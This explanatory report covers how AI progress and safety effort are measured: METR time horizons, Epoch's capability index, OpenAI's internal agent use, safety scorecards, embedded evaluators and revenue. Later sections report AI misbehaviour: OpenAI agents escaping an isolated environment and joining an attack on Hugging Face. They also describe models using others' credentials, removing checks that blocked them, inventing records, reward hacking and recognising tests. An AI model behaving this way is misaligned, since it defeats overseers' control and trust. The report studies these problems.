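In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its tests that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table's figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's (2026) announcement of that revision. The figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

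| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
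| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The intervals are wider for the newest models because few tasks are hard enough to test them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. It calls any result above 16 hours unreliable, and just five tasks are that long. Cheating is also more of a problem on long tasks. On those over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that the software had scored as successes, according to Metavert. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours until it corrected an error in its curve fitting.

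How fast the horizon grows depends on the period and the set of tasks:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its oldest models' original scores instead of retesting them. Before 2024 the horizon grew about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. The two figures for the period since 2024 correspond to growth of 10-fold and 17-fold a year.

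Much of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Extrapolated over three years, a doubling time of 89 days gives a horizon about five times as long as a doubling time of 109 days.

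In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler examined the human times, which METR's fit treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14 per cent, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. This would not hold if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the published data can't rule out.

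A separate problem is METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models without this assumption and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

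This weakens the trend for 2023 and 2024, when models were crossing the flat region, but not the later trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, and the 12-fold rise from it to Claude Opus 4.6 took just under a year, a doubling every 97 days. Growth was fast even at the slow end of the range, since the interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time of 57 to 149 days.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

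The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on a single set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. In its basic form, the calculation assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

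Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Suppose a is 0.1 for both benchmarks and the old one has a difficulty of 130. A model that scores 73 per cent on the old benchmark has a capability of 140. If the same model scores 27 per cent on the new benchmark, the new one's difficulty is 150. Another model that scores 50 per cent on the new benchmark then has a capability of 150, even if it was never tested on the old one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

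Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among other models. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 143 in December 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Models with similar scores are hard to rank because their intervals can overlap. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166 and overlaps almost entirely with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier.

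In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that when reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well they predicted the following months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. Testing predictions is a better way to choose a curve than seeing which fits the whole record best, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly.

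On the three measures that sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data better than a single line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth, so faster improvement means a shorter doubling time. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data support a speed-up but don't determine its exact rate.

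These three measures all lean towards programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers, and developers have deliberately worked on both. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. The contrary result from WeirdML is also weak evidence, since the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

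ECI and the time horizon are closely related among the models METR has tested, with about five ECI points corresponding to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If ECI rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested, including those too strong for its tasks. Estimates for these stronger models depend on the relationship continuing beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

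### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI described how its staff use coding agents, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday staff worked. Before June, agents had run for less total time than staff worked.

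These are measures of input, like the compute in a training run. An agent that spends all night on a bug and fails adds as much to them as one that succeeds. OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

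The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November and gave success rates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Usage had grown even faster. The median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 in October, up from $1,500 in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This figure isn't comparable with September's 3.1, which OpenAI calculated per workday of human labour.

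Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The second and fourth rows below come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
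| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. As a rough estimate, moving a tenth of all tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top would raise overall success by about five percentage points. More than 40 per cent of tasks would have to move to produce the whole 23-point rise for two-to-four-hour tasks. A change in the mix of these kinds of work could therefore account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

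Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks of the same kind and length, which would hide progress. Other users are giving agents longer tasks too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. The study measured what people requested, however, and the agent may not have completed those tasks.

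### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used these records to challenge forecasts based on tests. He writes that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart covering a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam puts the 80 per cent point on that chart at about nine minutes.

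Naam then used the rule of five ECI points per doubling to predict the horizons from test results. The predictions were about nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

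Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about both AI's present abilities and their future growth, and that forecasters should switch to data from real work. He accepts that the charts may be correct about the tests themselves. The dispute is therefore over how far results on METR's tasks apply to ordinary work at an AI company, which depends on several differences between the two.

### Why the two kinds of record differ

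The people METR timed were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but each task was new to them. Someone who works on a project every day may finish the same task up to ten times as fast, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for such an insider, a task that took METR's participants nine hours would count as less than one hour at OpenAI, and the gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four. This is the largest correction available, but it is uncertain because neither record measures an insider's time, which the classifier only estimates.

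Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the human times more broadly, calling the sample of people exceedingly small and biased. ErnestScribbler's results suggest this matters a good deal for comparing METR's hours with OpenAI's, but much less for METR's growth rate.

Unclear or impossible requests can sharply reduce a model's 80 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a b of 1 has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible to fulfil, because they are ambiguous, ask for something that can't be done, or depend on a broken tool, the model must complete 94 per cent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 per cent overall. It can do that only for tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon therefore falls by three quarters, while its 50 per cent horizon falls by only 30 per cent, to 2.8 hours. If 20 per cent of requests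 were impossible, the model would have no 80 per cent horizon.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and says other assumptions about them would not change the main conclusions. But the example shows why changing that adjustment by a few percentage points can make the answer several times larger or smaller. The 80 per cent figure is a reasonable guide to how much people can delegate without checking, but a poor guide to how hard a task the model can do when someone has specified it well.

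METR had made similar points about context and tidiness before Naam's essay. On its time horizons page, it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, because real jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and results that software can't score. In the original study, agents also did worse on messier tasks.

Automatic scoring also makes the tests easier. In METR's (2025) follow-up, agents worked on 18 real issues from two large software projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. A later study, listed in METR's *Notes*, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a popular benchmark's tests. If maintainers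 would reject half of the passing work, even a model that passes every test can't reach 80 per cent success by their standard.

The choice of 80 per cent also affects how fast progress appears. OpenAI's figures for March and October are enough to draw METR's kind of curve for each month, if one takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups of tasks:

| Success without help | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
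|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are rough estimates. Each curve is fitted exactly to two points, so its shape cannot be checked, and the 80 per cent values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the bottom row is consistent with Naam's claim that growth at 80 per cent has been slow. The top row is much closer to METR's trend, in which the horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Agents at OpenAI improved on long tasks about as quickly as the tests would suggest, but their reliability on short tasks improved much less.

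The 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates in METR's tests, so the choice between them hardly affects a forecast, but at OpenAI it makes a large difference. The 80 per cent figure, or a stricter one, is a better guide to when companies can leave agents unsupervised, and Naam is right that it gives little support to the fastest scenarios. The 50 per cent figure, which has more than doubled in seven months, is more relevant to work where a person checks the result and can easily try again.

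### METR's revision of November 2026

METR acknowledged early in 2026 that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. On 20 November it published a revision by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added some tasks far longer than those in the original set and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

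In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, but the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

A score of zero on the design task is hard to express as a time horizon. The curve is based on the assumption that a model which fails at tasks of one length would succeed at some shorter length, but a model that can't tell a useful test from a useless one may fail whether the job takes a person an hour or a week. For such work, separate success rates for each kind of task, like those OpenAI published in November, are more informative than a single number of hours.

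## Measuring the effort put into alignment

A model with a long time horizon may still cheat on a task, exceed its permissions or mislead its user. Developers work to prevent this, and forecasters want to know whether that effort is keeping pace with capability. Available records describe inputs (researchers, funding and compute), activity (papers, evaluations and outside assessments) or results (how models behave).

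An increase in alignment inputs or activity doesn't show that models behave better, partly because developers often work harder on safety after something goes wrong. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and that hundreds of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to many more training runs. Anyone who judged safety by the compute used for monitoring would have rated OpenAI higher because of the failure. More thorough testing also uncovers more faults, so a careful developer may report more misbehaviour than a careless one.

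### Counting researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates how many people work on AI safety, in full-time equivalents. The last column is calculated from its two totals.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical, such as governance | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

An exponential curve fitted to the number of technical staff gives slower growth of 21 per cent a year, or a doubling every 3.6 years. The fivefold rise in non-technical work is hard to believe. One commenter on the analysis thought governance work had grown more slowly than technical research even over the last three years, so the 2022 estimate may well have missed people already doing it.

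The same commenter guessed that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, because OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and the yearly number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. If safety research grows by 21 per cent a year and capability research by 35 per cent, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers falls by about a tenth each year. OpenAI's headcount is weak evidence of growth in capability research, since many of its new employees presumably sell or run products.

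The count covers organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it, through research, governance or advocacy. A reader commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. The author had not heard of the ones the reader listed and promised to add them. If a compiler adds newly found organisations without also correcting the counts for earlier years, the growth rate will be too high.

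Staff inside the large developers are harder to classify. Suppose a company has 50 people in a team called "alignment", 150 who test models and build monitors, and 300 who train models to follow instructions. Its safety staff could number 50, 200 or 500, depending on which groups are counted. Training models to follow instructions is the hardest work to classify, because it makes the product more useful as well as better behaved. A reorganisation could also change the smallest figure without changing anyone's work.

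### Papers and grants

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found roughly 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, about 2 per cent of all AI research. That is about 5,000 a year, or about 17 for each of the 300 technical researchers counted in 2022, so the observatory evidently includes a much broader field than the headcount covers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses another category, "responsible AI", which includes privacy and the ownership of AI systems. It finds more safety benchmarks, more organisations with responsible-AI policies and more countries with safety institutes, but concludes that these are growing too slowly to keep up with deployment.

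Safety's share of publications can also rise because companies publish less of their other research. If 2 in every 100 papers concern safety and companies keep 20 of the other 98 secret, the share rises to 2.5 per cent without any new safety research. This is plausible because leading developers have become more secretive about how they train their models.

Philanthropic grants are easier to trace. In his 2023 overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder at the time, spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. OpenAI's research compute alone cost about a hundred times as much in 2024. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance because grants exclude companies' own spending on safety. Companies seldom publish that figure, and it would depend on the same choices about whom to count.

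Additional money may not buy a proportionate amount of work either. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard. Barnes worries that too few people can evaluate advanced models independently. If she is right, a forecaster who sees funding double should expect the amount of evaluation to less than double.

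### Compute for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on aligning superhuman AI over four years. It dissolved the team ten months later. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received that much computing power.

OpenAI's more recent *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, whether to answer a user or to generate attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. This estimate measures something different from the earlier figure.

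In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

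OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, which may have critical hacking abilities, it also requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools. To find what share of a company's compute monitoring takes, one also needs to know how much inference it covers:

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × f

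where f is monitored inference as a share of the company's compute. If f is 10 per cent, monitoring takes 2 per cent of the total. If f is 50 per cent, it takes 10 per cent. OpenAI gives no value for f, and it cautions that the overhead itself varies substantially between workloads.

Of the two numbers, f would be more useful to forecasters, because a rise in it would mean that monitors cover more of what OpenAI's models do. The overhead could fall just because OpenAI had built more efficient monitors that worked equally well. Both numbers leave out most alignment work in the narrower sense. OpenAI treats monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards. Monitoring detects misbehaviour, while alignment work, such as rewarding honesty and penalising attempts to exploit graders, is meant to make it less likely. OpenAI has not put a number on the compute used for alignment work, or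 on what it lost by delaying research while it secured its systems.

### Company scorecards

Scorecards combine many kinds of evidence about a company. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers from the companies. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows how the nine companies did, based on the institute's grades.

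| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic came first overall with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades can exaggerate small differences and hide larger ones. Anthropic's C+ was 0.04 points short of a B−, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C although they were 0.27 points apart. If one of the seven reviewers had marked Anthropic a full grade higher in every domain, its score would have risen by 0.14 and its letter grade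 to B−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling much more capable AI. This may be because publishing documents is easier than working out how to control such systems. The reviewers judged the companies' attempts to solve the control problem "entirely inadequate".

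The overall score is hard to use as a measure of alignment effort because it also reflects safety benchmark results and conduct such as Anthropic's military work, which reviewers criticised. A company could therefore lose points for a defence contract while putting more people on alignment. The score also counts promises, which companies can withdraw. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

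Successive editions of the index show only a rough trend. The 2024 edition covered six companies and the December 2025 edition covered eight (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Between that edition and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers saw evidence only up to 3 June, so OpenAI's lead in risk assessment predates the attack on Hugging Face.

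The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is narrower, scoring companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, compute, models and how the models are used. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, as with the two editions of the AI Agent Index, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since the index measures disclosure, a company could also score highly while admitting that it had done little on safety.

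### Evaluators inside the companies

Public documents give little insight into alignment work because companies decide what goes into them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators have faced similar limits. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

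Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't know whether Anthropic would have vetoed a harsher one. METR also worked only from the report itself.

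In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers that Anthropic is setting up:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
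|---|---|---|
| 1 | narrow investigations | only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | more information | without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | similar to an employee's | much as in tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. It may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies, unlike banks, choose who evaluates them.

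OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
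| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training |
| METR | alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined assignment, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.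 If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they can talk to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Mowshowitz also objects to the broken promise but considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable.

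The arrangements are still a large increase in outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 person-days on site, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Apollo's six people working for four months would be about 500 person-days. Time on site is easy to count and worth tracking if forecasters also record what the evaluators can see and who controls publication, because evaluators may learn more in a hundred days with access to training data than in a thousand spent interviewing staff whom the company has selected.

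### Why results are getting harder to read

Tests of behaviour measure what forecasters want to know more directly than any of these counts do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. One group of tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gaps this large probably reflect real differences in behaviour, although the test has only 25 scenarios.

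A company can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. In prompt injection tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Such rates depend on how hard the tester tries. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 150 attempts against Gemini 4 Argon would succeed at least once about 21 per cent of the time.

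The greater difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In November 2026, METR reported on a study of 19 alignment and 36 capability evaluations, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Making tests more realistic only partly helps. In earlier work, the Institute removed most of the clues in the test environment, but models could still identify alignment evaluations from the task itself when asked.

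A simple calculation shows what this does to a trend. The rate of misbehaviour that a test measures is

m = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where a is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and r₂ is its rate in the others. Suppose r₁ is 1 per cent and r₂ is 10 per cent. If a is 30 per cent, the measured rate is 7.3 per cent. If a later model suspects a test 90 per cent of the time but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.9 per cent. A forecaster would see misbehaviour drop by almost three quarters although the model would behave no better in real use.

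Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and thinks that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose may help explain it. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models, even though they underestimated how often the models respected warnings in real use.

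Most published figures on awareness concern a, but the size of the bias also depends on the difference between r₁ and r₂. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. This figure is much lower than the AI Security Institute's because influencing a choice is a stricter criterion than considering the possibility of a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't correct the test results without this information.

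OpenAI supplements fixed tests with two other methods. The first is to monitor models as they work during training and inside the company. This avoids artificial tasks, but it makes models hard to compare because users and assignments change and monitors miss some misbehaviour. The second is to have different models continue the same recorded conversations, which keeps the tasks constant. If the original conversation used tools, another model simulates their responses, and errors in the simulation can show the model being tested that it is in a test.

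The remaining method uses AI agents as auditors. They repeatedly alter a task and observe how the model responds, with considerable compute available for the search. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can uncover failures too rare to appear in ordinary use, but the number found depends on how long the search runs. OpenAI therefore turns confirmed findings into fixed tests, which it can use to compare models until the models learn to recognise these tests too.

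## Revenue, users and adoption

Records of AI sales and use don't depend on artificial tasks, because customers use AI for their own work. This matters because models increasingly detect safety tests.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | recent sales, scaled up to a year | price changes and one-off payments |
| Active users | people or accounts that used a service at least once in a day, week or month | how much each of them used it |
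| Tokens processed | the text, images and sound that models read and write | the size of the model and the value of its output |
| Business surveys | firms or employees that report using AI | how much of the work involves AI |
| Public polls | adults who report using AI | use that people don't notice, such as summaries in search results |

### From one month's sales to an annual rate

Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Two companies that together took in $8.75 billion in July would have annualised revenue of $105 billion. If their monthly revenue had quadrupled at a steady pace over the past year, they would have taken in only about $60 billion in the 12 months to July. If it quadrupled again at the same pace, they would take in about $240 billion in the next 12 months.

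Multiplying a month's revenue by 12 also magnifies anything unusual about that month. A one-off contract worth $500 million adds $6 billion to the annual rate. A company that charges by the token can show 11 per cent more revenue in a 31-day month than in February.

The $105 billion figure for OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 is an estimate from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published for Epoch AI. It equals about a thousandth of the world economy. The last column below is calculated from their growth rates.

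| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth per year since the previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× | 7.4 months |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× | 4.1 months |

Growth may have slowed during 2026. The two companies had reportedly reached about $55 billion by the end of March, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months in the first quarter and 4.3 months after that. The dates and amounts are too uncertain to take this literally, as You and Bye point out.

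OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. However, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only what the platform passes on. If a third of Anthropic's sales went through platforms that kept a fifth of the price, OpenAI's method would reduce the $65 billion to about $61 billion. Anthropic's figure would have to fall by almost 40 per cent to match OpenAI's, so accounting alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

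Adding up the revenue of every company in the industry can count the same money twice. If a customer pays $20 for a coding assistant and its maker pays $15 of that to Anthropic for tokens, the two companies report a combined $35 in revenue. In June 2026, the newsletter Exponential View, which removes such duplicates, estimated the generative AI market at about $175 billion a year.

### Users, polls and business surveys

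A company can earn more than a rival that has many more users. In March 2026, 31 per cent of American adults had used OpenAI's ChatGPT in the past week and 3 per cent had used Anthropic's Claude, according to a poll of 2,021 people by Ipsos (2026). Four months later, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about one and a half times OpenAI's, probably because a business running coding agents pays far more than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

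The number of people who set up a product is a weaker measure of adoption than the number of active users, because it includes people who never come back. This matters for personal agents, which can send email or buy things through accounts the user connects. In October 2026, CNA reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its competing agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Meta's figure is good evidence of interest at launch, but to judge adoption, a forecaster would need to know how many of those people still gave the agent work a month later and how many trusted it to spend money.

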